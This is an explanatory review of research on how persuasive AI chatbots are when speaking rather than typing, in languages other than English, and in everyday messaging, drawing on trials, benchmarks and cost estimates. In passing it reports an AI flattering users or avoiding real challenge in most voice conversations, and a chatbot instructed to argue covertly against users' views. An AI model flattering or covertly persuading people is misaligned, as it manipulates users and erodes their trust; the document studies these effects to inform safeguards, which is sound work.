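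Better discernment would not necessarily protect people from persuasion. In the British experiments, most of the AI's claims were accurate, and the false ones did not seem to make it more persuasive. Someone who could spot every falsehood might still change their mind after hearing 20 true facts that all supported one side.

*Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries, found that people rate true news as much more accurate than false news when researchers ask them to judge its accuracy. It suggests that people still fall for false stories because they may lack the motivation to use this skill. A persuasive conversation does not usually prompt people to stop and assess accuracy, so their performance on a headline test may be a poor predictor of how they would respond to a chatbot.

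To measure protection against persuasion, an experiment has to include a persuader. Researchers would randomly assign people to receive the training or not, and separately assign them to a persuasive AI or a neutral one. The protection is then

$$(\text{persuasive AI} - \text{neutral AI})_{\text{untrained}} - (\text{persuasive AI} - \text{neutral AI})_{\text{trained}}$$

If the AI moved untrained people 8 points and trained people 5, the training would have prevented 3 points of persuasion. Orchinik and Rand came close to this comparison when they warned some Americans about AI persuasion before a political chat. None of the trials in Uttar Pradesh, Lahore or Bihar included a persuasive AI, so they did not measure how much one would move either trained or untrained people.

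Two newer trials involve AI, but neither tests an AI that tries to mislead people in conversation. *Countering Deepfake Misinformation Among Low Digital Literacy Populations* (Ali, Qazi and Raza, 2024) is a registered trial in Lahore on teaching people to recognise false news, including deepfakes (realistic fake media made with AI). In a second registered trial, *Impact of Using Generative AI based Podcasts for Countering Misinformation* (Ali and Qazi, 2025), participants hear a ten-minute AI-generated podcast about critical thinking. This would test whether spoken material from an AI can change how people judge news, but the aim is again to protect them from misinformation.

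The Bihar course is more informative about persuasion than the trials that gave people tips, because its teachers also argued for particular conclusions about health, such as the value of vaccines. It changed some beliefs among young people who were mostly offline, so limited internet access does not make people unpersuadable. But the teachers were human, had official backing and met their pupils several times, and their message was true. An AI trying to persuade someone in one phone call would have few of these advantages.

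These trials are more informative about safeguards. Suppose a developer finds that its model is very persuasive and plans to reduce the danger with a short warning that it has tested on an online panel. The Indian experiment with tips gives the developer good reason to test the warning separately on people who are less educated and rarely online. If the warning works only for the panel, these people would remain exposed, whether the AI persuades them more or less than it persuades the panel.

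## Whether results from text hold for speech

Someone who can't follow a chatbot's messages on a screen may understand the same chatbot over the phone. Nearly all AI persuasion results so far come from typed conversations, so applying them to a voice system assumes that people respond to speech much as they do to text. In several newer experiments, an AI has changed people's opinions by talking to them aloud. But these experiments mostly compare one voice with another, or spoken persuasion with no persuasion, so it is unclear whether speech persuades people more or less than text does.

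### What changes when people listen

Speech doesn't require reading, which matters most for people with low literacy. Someone who can't read would take in nothing from a written argument but could take in most of it by hearing it.

Listeners, though, can't skip a dull paragraph or go back to an odd figure as readers can, and they have to keep up with the speaker. This could weaken persuasion, because people may miss claims, or strengthen it, because they have less time to question the claims they hear. In their comparison of AI with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that even in text, the AI's long, fast messages left people little chance to think of objections. If so, they would have expected the AI's effect to fade faster than the human persuaders' effect, but it did not.

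A voice also conveys tone, accent, apparent age and gender, and sometimes a particular person's identity. Nautilus describes a mother who wired $5,400 to a scammer after hearing a short recording of what sounded like her daughter in a panic. The magazine also reports research in which people found voices similar to their own more persuasive. Text-based tests don't measure the effect of hearing a familiar voice or one similar to the listener's own.

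### How many claims fit into six minutes

In the British text experiments, the AI persuaded people more when it made more factual claims, so it should persuade them less in a medium that fits fewer claims into the same time. Six minutes is a realistic length for comparing media, since PsyPost reports that the AI conversations about the US election lasted about that long.

In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues had people in Britain discuss feminism aloud with GPT-4o. Conversations averaged 1,310 words in 10.4 minutes, or about 126 words a minute for both speakers together. In the typed conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues ran, the AI alone produced about 126 words a minute, typically writing six replies of about 294 words each over 14 minutes.

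People read faster than this, because the 14 minutes include their typing time. If they typed for half the conversation, they read about 250 words a minute during the other half.

The AI made about 37 claims per typed conversation, or one every 48 words. The version held to debaters' length and speed made only about 12, but at a higher density of one every 29 words. The table applies both densities to speech, using an assumed figure for the AI's share of the talking.

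| Six-minute conversation | Words from the AI | Claims | Predicted effect compared with typing, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 756 | 16 | 0 |
| Spoken, AI talks half the time, one claim per 48 words | 379 | 8 | −2.6 |
| Spoken, AI talks three quarters of the time, one claim per 48 words | 568 | 12 | −1.1 |
| Spoken, AI talks half the time, one claim per 29 words | 379 | 13 | −0.8 |
| Spoken, AI talks three quarters of the time, one claim per 29 words | 568 | 19 | +0.7 |

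The last column uses the finding that cutting the AI's claims from 37 to 12 reduced its effect by 4.2 points. Persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, which means that each doubling added about the same number of points. If the AI makes $c$ claims in speech and 16 in text, the predicted difference is

$$4.2 \times \frac{\ln(c/16)}{\ln(37/12)}$$

This gives a loss of 2.6 points for eight claims. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest a similar loss of 2.4 points, because each claim in them was associated with about 0.3 points of persuasion.

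The number of claims therefore gives little reason to expect speech to be much less persuasive than typing for good readers. A one-way recorded message would lose more compared with text, because someone reading 250 words a minute covers about twice as much as someone listening at 126.

The prediction reverses for weak readers. Someone who reads 40 words a minute would read 240 words in six minutes, even without stopping to type a reply, and would encounter about five claims. Every spoken conversation in the table contains more claims than that.

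These predictions apply results from text to speech, which differs from text in other ways too. Part of the 4.2-point loss may have come from waiting about 92 seconds for each reply, which would not happen in a spoken conversation. People rated the slower, briefer AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, but 7.5 points higher on how human it seemed. Speech may make an AI seem even more human, and the calculation does not include any effect this would have on persuasion.

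### Experiments with AI voices

In one of the most detailed experiments with spoken AI, Frantzi and colleagues recruited 616 people in Britain through Prolific, with quotas for sex and political affiliation. Participants answered, on a scale from 0 to 10, whether feminism had not gone far enough or had gone too far. The control group recorded a short statement of their own views. Everyone else talked with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes and could interrupt it.

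The researchers randomly assigned the model to maintain one of two opposing positions or gave it no position. They never told it to persuade anyone. The table shows shifts in opinion relative to the control group, converted to a 100-point scale.

| Position given to the AI | Shift in opinion | Conversations in which the AI offered new evidence | Conversations in which it addressed the person's own reasons |
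|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism has not gone far enough | 9.6 points toward "not far enough" | 98% | 85% |
| Feminism has gone too far | 3.8 points toward "too far" | 88% | 52% |
| None | 3.7 points toward "not far enough" | 73% | 74% |

The largest shift was 9.6 points (95% confidence interval about 6.5 to 12.7). Typed conversations in Britain, where the models did have instructions to persuade, produced similar shifts of 8.6 to 11.8 points. The subjects and scales differ, so the similarity could be a coincidence. The experiment shows that an AI can change opinions through speech, but it had no text group, so it doesn't show whether typing would have changed them more.

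What the AI said seems to have mattered in speech too. When it had to argue that feminism had gone too far, it was more evasive than when it argued the other side, and it addressed the reasons of only 24.5% of the people who disagreed. However, there may also be more good arguments for one position than for the other.

The AI also flattered people or avoided seriously challenging them in 87% to 98% of conversations. People rated these conversations as more persuasive, but their opinions moved no further than other people's. Asking users how convincing a voice assistant is could therefore mislead its developer.

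*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tested both speech and text with PersuasionTrace, a tool that can record people's opinions after every message from the AI. In the audio group, 24 Americans from Prolific spoke with GPT-5 for four turns and moved further toward the AI's position than people who discussed an unrelated subject (p = 0.002). So did 32 people who typed about standard debate topics and 106 who typed about a decision in their own lives.

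Moore and colleagues compared each of these groups with the control group but did not compare audio with text. A group of 24 would be large enough to detect only a very large difference. The audio group also saw a transcript of the conversation, which someone who can't read could not have used. Some of the group may have read the arguments more than they listened to them.

In *The Sound of Persuasion*, a much larger experiment from Brigham Young University in the United States, AI agents phoned 4,300 people and tried to change their views on an assigned political topic. All the agents had the same instructions, but the researchers randomly gave each one a male-sounding or female-sounding voice. This let them separate the effect of the voice from differences in how men and women tend to argue.

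Overall, the voice's apparent gender made no detectable difference. But female-sounding voices were less persuasive when the political position clashed with gender stereotypes, an effect not found for male-sounding voices. The experiment randomized the voice and not the medium, so it doesn't show how the calls would compare with typed messages. It does suggest an extra difficulty in applying voice results abroad, because expectations of men and women vary between countries and the same voice could help an argument in one place and hurt it in another.

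Results from real sales calls support the same conclusion. In *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran five randomized field experiments with 123,946 chatbot calls. Plain statements worked better than questions, and gentle or stern voices worked better than flirtatious ones. A voice's apparent age had no overall effect, and its gender mattered only in combination with its tone. The best voice also varied with the customer's gender, the product's price, the type of city and whether the call came on a weekend. A test that used one voice might therefore not predict the effect of another.

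OpenAI tested speech and text separately for its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) and rated the model's persuasion risk as low for voice and medium for text. These ratings don't show that speech is less persuasive than text, because the text test measured opinions on political topics, while the voice test measured hypothetical party preferences among more than 3,800 people in the United States.

The voice test also compared the AI with human speakers. The AI's recorded clips had 78% of the effect of human recordings, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of human ones. The AI could persuade people as much by voice as by text and still fall short of human speakers if human voices are especially persuasive. The test also predates the text models that out-persuaded champion debaters, so its figures probably understate what current voice models can do.

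None of these results comes from directly comparing people who heard an AI's argument with people who read it. *The AI's Poker Face* describes such evidence as sparse, and no 2026 experiment appears to have both randomized the medium and measured persuasion on an issue. The closest is *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which randomly assigned people to talk to ChatGPT by text or by voice for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The trial shows that such a comparison is practical, but it doesn't show which medium persuades more, because it measured whether people would choose an AI or a human to talk to about personal issues.

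Jain (2026), in *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation*, examined 957 spoken or typed debates with an AI opponent. Users chose the medium themselves, so differences between spoken and typed debates may partly reflect differences between the people who prefer each. Jain also studied the range of ideas people produced rather than how far they changed their minds.

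### Text, audio and video made by people

Researchers have compared formats more directly using messages from human communicators. In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) randomly showed 7,609 Americans political messages as videos or written transcripts, with a control condition. People were more likely to believe that an event had happened if they saw it on video, but video had only a slightly larger effect than text on their attitudes and intentions.

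A video adds both a voice and pictures, so this result suggests that hearing a message makes little difference to people who could have read it. It is much weaker evidence about people who couldn't, because they would get nothing from a transcript, and the video's advantage over the transcript would be the video's entire effect.

*Seeing Is Believing*, an experiment in India, tested audio separately from text and video. Interviewers approached 180 people in and around Delhi and Patna and presented a false story in Hindi on a phone, as text, audio or video. Average credibility ratings on a seven-point scale were 4.58 for video, 3.94 for audio and 3.87 for text. People found video significantly more credible than audio or text, which they rated nearly the same.

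The gap between audio and text has a margin of error of about half a point, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The researchers also found no sign that format mattered more in rural areas than in cities, but they had only about 30 people for each combination of format and location. Only 1.7% of the sample had stopped at primary school, so most of the rural participants could have read the text.

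In a larger study of corrections to false claims, voice messages reduced belief in the claims more than text or images did. Shorenstein Center's *Understanding Misinformation on Mobile Instant Messengers (MIMs) in Developing Countries* (2020) covers survey experiments with about 1,800 mobile internet users in India and 2,000 in Pakistan. Participants rated a false claim that suited their politics. They then received a correction in a randomly chosen format (voice message, text or image) and imagined that it came from someone they knew.

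One possible reason comes from interviews in India and Nigeria, where people described voice messages as an easy, familiar way to get information that they could listen to with the phone in a pocket while doing something else. This fits well with people who get their information mainly by listening. A correction is also closer to AI persuasion than general tips on spotting false news are.

Even so, the participants were mostly educated and lived in cities. In India, 80% had a qualification beyond high school and 88% lived in urban areas. Only about half in each country passed the attention checks. The result is evidence that speech can be more effective than text among people who read, at least when a message seems to come from someone they know. It does not show how much a voice message from a stranger or an AI would persuade people who can't read.

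The two studies' results for audio may differ because of their size, or because a voice helps a friend's correction more than it helps an anonymous rumour. Neither study gives developers a reliable number for converting a text result into a voice result.

### People who rely on voice

Automated phone calls can reach people who would never open a chatbot. In *Press 1 for Roads* (2025), Golden, Gulzar and Sonnet worked with 40 provincial politicians in Pakistan before the 2018 election and gave half of them the chance to record questions for their constituents. Automated calls played the questions to a representative sample of households, who could respond on their phones. The politicians saw a summary of the answers and could record a second call in reply.

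More than 17% of the citizens in the study responded, by the most cautious estimate. Fewer than 10% took part in most earlier studies of this kind, which relied mainly on text messages. One of them also used automated calls and had a rate of 4.3%, so voice alone probably doesn't explain the higher response rate. Golden and colleagues credit their design, in which the politician started the exchange and the citizen only had to answer.

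The calls did not detectably improve citizens' opinions of their politicians or their support for them at the election. The messages came from human politicians and asked what people wanted rather than arguing for a position, so the study did not test AI persuasion. Golden and colleagues think the politicians lacked the money and administrative support to act on the answers, which would give citizens little reason to think better of them. The null result is therefore poor evidence that voice messages fail to persuade.

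The response rate is more useful, because the share of people who engage limits a campaign's overall effect. If a call moved those who engaged with it by 8 points, but only 17% engaged, the average effect across everyone called would be about 1.4 points.

In *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed*, Bhattacharya, Roessler and Tibanywana (2026) registered a trial in Tanzania of an AI assistant that speaks. They used an automated voice survey to recruit 3,000 people who run a small business or hope to, then randomly divided them into four groups of 750. One group could phone the assistant and ask it questions in Kiswahili, another got recorded lessons on credit and business, a third got both, and a control group got neither. People with access to the assistant could make five free calls a month for six months.

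The researchers planned to interview about 1,200 participants by phone afterwards and measure their borrowing, knowledge of loans, confidence in running a business and access to advice. These outcomes do not measure whether the AI can persuade people to adopt a position, because it answers whatever they ask and does not promote particular financial products. The trial could show whether advice from a spoken AI changes what people know and do, but people welcome advice more easily than persuasion.

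The study also found that people in the combined group used the assistant much less because of where it sat in the phone menu. A voice system removes the need to read, but callers still have to navigate spoken menus, so digital skill may still limit whom it reaches. The participants already used the phone service and had chosen to join the study, so they are probably better at navigating its menus than most people who have never used it.

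Neither study tests AI persuasion by voice among people who can't use the text version, which is the main gap. Comparing speech with text would not be enough. Text would have no effect on people who can't read, so speech would come out ahead even if it barely changed their minds. Researchers would need to compare a persuasive call with a neutral one, both among these people and among good readers. If the persuasive call moved good readers by 8 points and people who can't read by 12, for example, voice tests on online panels would understate the effect on the people most likely to depend on voice.

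## Whether results from English hold in other languages

To reach people who don't read, a voice system must speak a language they understand, but most AI persuasion experiments have been in English. Switching languages could change the result in three ways. The model may argue less well, and its safeguards and the tools developers use to check its output may work less well. People may also judge the speaker differently, for instance because they associate one language with home and another with government. The first two problems should be worst in low-resource languages, which have little text or speech available for training AI models.

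### Experiments in Hebrew, Japanese and Chinese

In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, Havin and Kleinman (2025) compared AI with human persuaders entirely in Hebrew. They asked 200 people five yes-or-no policy questions, such as whether to tax fatty food, and randomly assigned them to four groups of 50. Participants either chatted freely on the messaging app Telegram or read a paragraph on each question, and they knew whether the arguments came from GPT-4 or another person. Participants then answered the questions again.

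| Format | Answers changed, AI | Answers changed, human |
|---|---|---|
| Telegram conversation | 19.2% | 23.6% |
| Written paragraphs | 18.4% | 21.2% |

Havin and Kleinman concluded that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. But every group encountered someone else's opinions, so we can't tell how many answers would have changed anyway. The AI's opinions were also random, so it sometimes agreed with the participant from the start. People changed their answers more often after disagreement, especially in conversations, which suggests the discussions had some effect. The comparison is imprecise, because the 4.4-point gap between conversations with AI and conversations with humans has a margin of error of at least 7 points.

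The Hebrew result doesn't show that AI argues worse in Hebrew than in English. The models that beat expert humans in English were newer, and the earlier studies that Hölbling and colleagues combined had also found AI and humans equally persuasive on average. In the Hebrew study, a second model also shortened GPT-4's messages and matched them to the user's style, which left less room for facts and may have affected the result.

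*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) tested whether people in Japan copy an AI that changes its mind. The study recruited 480 people through the crowdworking site CrowdWorks and divided them into four groups of 120. In every group, GPT-4.1 argued by text for healthier eating over five turns. In three groups, a second AI, Yuu, took part as another target of the persuasion. Yuu began doubtful and then either changed its mind in the third turn or stayed doubtful. Two of these three groups had a friendly chat with Yuu first.

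| Yuu's role | Attitude change compared with having no Yuu, on a five-point scale |
|---|---|
| Came round, after a friendly chat | +0.27 |
| Came round, without a chat | −0.16 |
| Stayed doubtful, after a friendly chat | −0.36 |

These figures are calculated from the reported differences between groups, and only the last is statistically significant. A doubtful companion made the AI less persuasive, but a persuaded one did not make it detectably more persuasive than when it argued alone.

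The experiment can't show how much the AI persuaded people overall. Sasaki and Inaba first asked participants how often they ate regular meals or considered nutrition, but afterwards asked how often they would like to. Many people would like to eat better than they do, so the ratings could have risen without any persuasion. The comparison between groups is still fair because everyone answered the same questions.

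The Polish voter experiment is better evidence that AI can persuade people in languages other than English, because it compared AIs arguing for opposite sides. But Polish, Hebrew and Japanese all have many literate internet users, so results in these languages don't show whether AI would be as persuasive in a low-resource language.

A trial in China included more people with little schooling. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, studied 2,671 parents of girls in 180 school classes, and 38% of the parents had not gone beyond junior middle school. Parents in half the classes had access to a chatbot for two weeks. Of these, 7.1% had their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% in the control group. The relative increase was larger in rural areas, but the estimate there was too imprecise to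 show that rural parents were easier to persuade.

The chatbot did not detectably change parents' willingness to vaccinate. About three quarters were willing at the start, so the chatbot may mostly have prompted them to act on a view they already held. The parents also had to complete written surveys, and Chinese is not a low-resource language.

*Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake* (Wong, Chan and colleagues, 2025) found an even larger effect among 610 South Asians in Hong Kong, about a fifth of whom had no more than primary schooling. Right after the programme, 58% of those with the chatbot had received a flu vaccine, compared with 1% of the control group. But the multilingual chatbot followed a script, helped people book appointments and came with access to human assistants. The trial shows that practical help in a familiar language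 can change behaviour, but it didn't test a language model's arguments.

### Persuasive writing in English and Spanish

Weak output in one language might also discourage people from using a model in another. *Mind the Gap!* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2025) asked 32 bilingual writers to each write two adverts for the wildlife charity WWF, one in English and one in Spanish. Half started with English and half with Spanish. They could get help from a small version of Llama 3.1, which had done worse in Spanish on tests of following instructions and persuasive text.

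Writers who began in English asked the model to draft text for their English adverts 28 times, while those who had already used it in Spanish did so only 10 times. Biswas and colleagues concluded that people had wrongly judged the English tool by their experience with the Spanish one. This may be right, but the writers who started in English also used the tool more in Spanish. With only 16 people in each group, one group may have happened to include more people who were keen to use the tool.

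The difference in use had no detectable effect on persuasion. In a second experiment, 720 people in the United States read an advert in their native language and divided £1.50 between themselves and the charity. Donations were similar whichever order the writers had worked in. But most adverts raised no more than the charity's plain mission statement, so the experiment was a poor test of whether better writing persuades people more.

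Spanish-speaking women gave an average of £0.73 if they thought an AI had written the advert and £0.94 if they thought a human had. English speakers showed no such pattern. Participants couldn't reliably tell who had written an advert, and the researchers did not randomize participants' beliefs about this, so less generous people may simply have been quicker to suspect AI. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-written did not reduce their effect in earlier research.

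What people think of a chatbot may still affect how much it persuades them. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, which labeled GPT-4o as American or Chinese, people who considered it more objective changed their views more in three of four conditions. A chatbot might seem more or less objective in Hausa than in English, but neither experiment tested this.

### What models know in each language

Models tend to persuade people more when they supply more facts, so a model may be less persuasive if it has less information about a country or can't retrieve that information in the local language. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) separated these problems by asking eight models 100 questions about national statistics for Nigeria, Britain and the United States, in five languages.

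| Language of the question | Correct about Britain or the US | Correct about Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| English | about 50% | 20% |
| Yorùbá | about 27% | 11% |

Even in English, the models did much worse on the Nigerian questions. The strongest models lost little accuracy when the language changed. GPT-5.6 answered 28% of these questions correctly in English, 29% in Hausa and 22% in Yorùbá, whereas Mistral Large 3 fell from 17% in English to 7% in Hausa and 2% in Yorùbá.

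These questions asked for exact statistics, which are unusually hard. When Afolabi and colleagues tested their best model in English on all 54 African countries, it scored 98% on politics and 96% on culture but only 26% on statistics. A model could therefore make many points in a political argument but get the numbers wrong. The scores don't show how often this would happen, because refusals also counted as mistakes.

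Chatbots can write a language fluently and still answer questions less accurately in it. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, gave six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on BBC stories published the same day. The chatbots answered 79% of questions correctly on average in Hindi, and 89% to 91% in the other languages. They wrote fluent Hindi, but when searching for answers they cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet, and the English sources often gave different details.

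A model can do better in another language than in English. In *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026), a test of factual knowledge in Indian languages, Gemma 4 31B scored 66.9% in Hindi, 62.2% in English and 56.9% in Tamil. Model size also matters. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of the knowledge needed to teach reading in English and Swahili, the leading models scored above 90%, but small, cheap models scored much lower and had a wider gap between the two languages. Results from a leading model may therefore be a poor guide to the models that people can afford to use.

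### Checking what a model says

Biswas and colleagues cite research suggesting that safety training can hold less well in languages with little training data. Tools for checking a model's output can also perform worse outside English. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) tested how well models judge claims when they have the right evidence. A Llama model was correct 80% of the time in English but 18% in Romanian. Machine translation into English raised the Romanian figure to 51%.

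The British experiments used a model to count factual claims and judge their accuracy. The model could miscount or misjudge claims in another language, and researchers might then misunderstand why the AI was persuasive.

Automated judges of manipulative tactics also need separate checks in each language. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compared a judge's ratings of texts in 15 non-English languages with its ratings of the same texts translated into English. The ratings mostly agreed but differed more in some languages, such as Vietnamese. The agreement is encouraging, but a judge could miss the same tactic in both versions.

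### Speech, dialects and mixed languages

A voice chatbot also has to understand what the user says. Researchers usually measure this with the word error rate, the number of words a system gets wrong, misses or adds, as a percentage of the words spoken. *Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on unscripted phone conversations. Gemini 3 Pro had an error rate of 6.0% in Hindi and 8.5% in Bengali, but 18.4% in Bhojpuri and 25.6% in Maithili. Many people in Bihar speak Bhojpuri or Maithili, so a test in standard Hindi could underestimate the error rate for them.

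The gaps can be larger elsewhere:

- Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues (2026), in *PazaBench*, tested 52 publicly available systems in 39 African languages. Even the best typically had an error rate of about a third.
- The top system in *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026) had an error rate of 47.5%, compared with 5% to 15% for good systems in well-resourced languages.
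- On speech about farming, *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (2026) found that Google's system had an error rate of 16.2% in Hindi and 70.7% in Odia.

Even within one language, a system's accuracy can depend on the speaker's schooling. Bhogale, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Vimarsha*, found that Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was more than 5 points higher for Indians with no schooling than for graduates. Most other systems showed little difference, so the gap is a problem with particular systems, not an unavoidable result of how people with little schooling speak.

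Word error rates can also exaggerate how much a system misses. In *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages*, Chen, Adeleke and Downey (2026) found an error rate of 79% for Yorùbá words but only 15% for the features that make up their sounds. A listener or language model might still work out the meaning of a word with one wrong sound. But tones were the hardest part, and in Yorùbá a different tone can make a different word.

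Many people don't keep to one standard language. Bambara speakers often mix in French, and in the phone recordings, error rates reached 55% to 65% for Chhattisgarhi speakers living in Tamil Nadu, far from their home region. A persuasion test that requires such people to use one standard language doesn't measure how they would normally talk to a chatbot. Mixing languages does not always make a model perform much worse. In the Nigerian test, switching from English to Nigerian Pidgin, which draws heavily on English, lowered scores by less than 3 points.

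Dialect might also change how people judge a chatbot. A Bhojpuri speaker might find a chatbot that replies in formal Hindi more authoritative, or more distant. None of these studies measured that.

### From accuracy to persuasion

None of these benchmarks measured persuasion, so we can only infer what they imply about it. The simplest inference is that a less fluent model would be less persuasive. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) links AI's advantage to longer, more complex messages and more confident wording. A model that writes short or awkward sentences in Hausa could lose some of that advantage.

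Speech recognition errors may reduce a model's persuasiveness less than the error rates suggest. Personal information added little to persuasion in Britain, so a voice chatbot might still persuade someone even if it recognized only part of their replies. Recorded messages don't depend on speech recognition.

Lower accuracy could make persuasion more harmful without making it weaker. The Hindi results show that a model can stay fluent while becoming less accurate, and in Britain, false claims did not seem to make the AI less persuasive. Suppose a model makes 20 claims in an English conversation, 4 of them false, and moves people 8 points. Suppose that in Hausa it makes 15 claims, 6 of them false, and moves people 6 points. The Hausa version would look safer on a test that measured only persuasion, although people would hear 50% more false claims.

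*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that giving people information about an issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the least effective way to get them to sign a petition. If this holds in other languages, a model that knows few local facts could change few opinions but still be good at getting people to act.

### Why translated answers may not be comparable

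Comparing persuasion across languages also requires translated questions, and even an accurate translation can produce answers that aren't comparable. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) gave English and Chinese speakers matching questions about words such as "this" and "that". On one type of question, 81.5% of English speakers chose the same answer, compared with 52.0% of Chinese speakers. Speakers of different languages could easily differ as much in how they use phrases such as "somewhat agree".

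Some of these differences cancel out when researchers calculate a treatment effect. Suppose a person's true opinion is $x$ and their rating is

$$y = a + bx$$

Here $a$ is a tendency to give high or low ratings, and $b$ is how strongly the rating responds to a change in opinion. If persuasion moves the opinion from $x_0$ to $x_1$, the measured effect is

$$y_1 - y_0 = b(x_1 - x_0)$$

The tendency to give high or low ratings disappears, but $b$ does not. If an AI moves true opinion by 10 points in two languages, and $b$ is 1 in the first and 0.7 in the second, the measured effects are 10 and 7 points. The researcher would report an interaction between language and persuasion that came entirely from the questionnaire.

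Researchers could use bilingual people to test whether translating a questionnaire changes the measured effect of persuasion. After everyone hears the same persuasive or neutral message, researchers could randomly give half of them the questionnaire in each language. If the measured effect differed between the two versions, the questionnaire would be the likely cause. A match among bilinguals wouldn't guarantee a match for everyone else, because people who speak only one of the languages may use its scale differently.

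## Whether effects survive in everyday messaging and social life

Even in a spoken test in the listener's own language, researchers usually pay people to listen, and nearly everyone assigned to a persuasive conversation has one. In ordinary life, people first have to come across the message and give it their attention, and then they hear what their family and neighbours think of it.

### From a paid session to a total effect

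The average effect on everyone a persuader hopes to influence is the chance of exposure times the effect on the people exposed:

$$\text{total effect} = P(\text{exposed}) \times \text{effect on the exposed}$$

Velez and colleagues estimated both terms in an eight-week American experiment. They built their own chatbot platform and paid 3,160 registered voters from three states to hold at least ten conversations a week. For one group, the chatbot argued against the person's view on universal basic income (regular government payments to everybody) whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

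The researchers expected the covert argument to reach nearly everyone in the first group, but after five weeks it had reached only a third of them. They then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, which raised the share to 60%. Even then, basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

Covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations on average. The instruction to persuade raised the share of people who encountered the assigned argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those people was about 0.034 / 0.51 = 0.067 standard deviations. The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. It shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, compared with a statistically insignificant 1 point for eight weeks of covert argument.

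Limited exposure explains only part of this gap. If the covert argument had been as persuasive as the open one, the total effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 standard deviations, about five times the actual figure. The rest of the gap comes from what happened once people were exposed. The covert chatbot typically used 54 words of a conversation to discuss basic income, against 212 in the open chat. Some of its effect may also have faded before the final survey, since people whose conversations gave it an opening to make the argument in the last 24 hours shifted their views more.

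Repetition did not make up for the weak dose. People whose usual topics gave the chatbot the most chances to persuade saw more than twice as many arguments as those whose topics gave it the fewest, but their views shifted no more. People in the covert group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

Both terms could differ for someone who reads little. Americans rarely raise politics with a chatbot. According to Velez and colleagues, elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's Claude in the last week of September 2026. A farmer who depends on a voice assistant for crop prices and health advice might give it more chances to persuade them on those subjects, or might hang up as soon as it changed the subject.

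### What it costs to start a conversation

A campaign could instead persuade people openly and pay to reach them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose...* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimated that this would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaign adverts.

The estimate began with two survey experiments with 10,417 Americans recruited through Prolific. Chatbots were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates and real campaign adverts. In the first experiment, the chatbot and a three-minute video each raised support for giving undocumented immigrants cheaper college tuition by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 points remained five weeks later. The researchers used the 5-point figure to calculate costs.

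| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Share of the survey effect assumed to survive in real life | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | 1% | $100 |
| Chatbot, reached through Meta adverts | $3.68 | 100% | $74 |
| Chatbot, reached through Meta adverts offering $1 | $2.64 | 100% | $53 |
| Chatbot, people recruited through Prolific | $2.39 | 100% | $48 |

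If the YouTube advert's effect of 5 percentage points fell to 1% of its size, it would be 0.05 percentage points, or one person in 2,000. At five cents a view, 2,000 views cost $100.

The chatbot's apparent advantage depends on the figures in the third column. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an advert's survey effect would survive on YouTube. The median answer was 14%, but they used the lowest, 1%, because real campaigns often have tiny effects. At 14%, the advert would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, it would cost $340 to $530 per persuaded voter. Whenever both methods lose the same share of their effect, the advert is 48 to 74 times cheaper.

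Some difference between the shares is reasonable, because someone typing replies to a chatbot is probably paying more attention than someone waiting for a video to start. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge they may have overstated the chatbot's real-world effect, partly because panel members engaged with it more readily than people who came through Meta.

Reaching enough people is a bigger obstacle than cost. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert offering $1, only 73 (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. If the chatbot shifted those 73 by an average of 5 points, the average effect on everyone who saw the advert would be 0.009 × 5 = 0.045 points. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign recruiting there would soon run out of people. Models have become more persuasive than expert humans since the study, which would lower the cost per persuaded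 voter but would not by itself make more people start a conversation.

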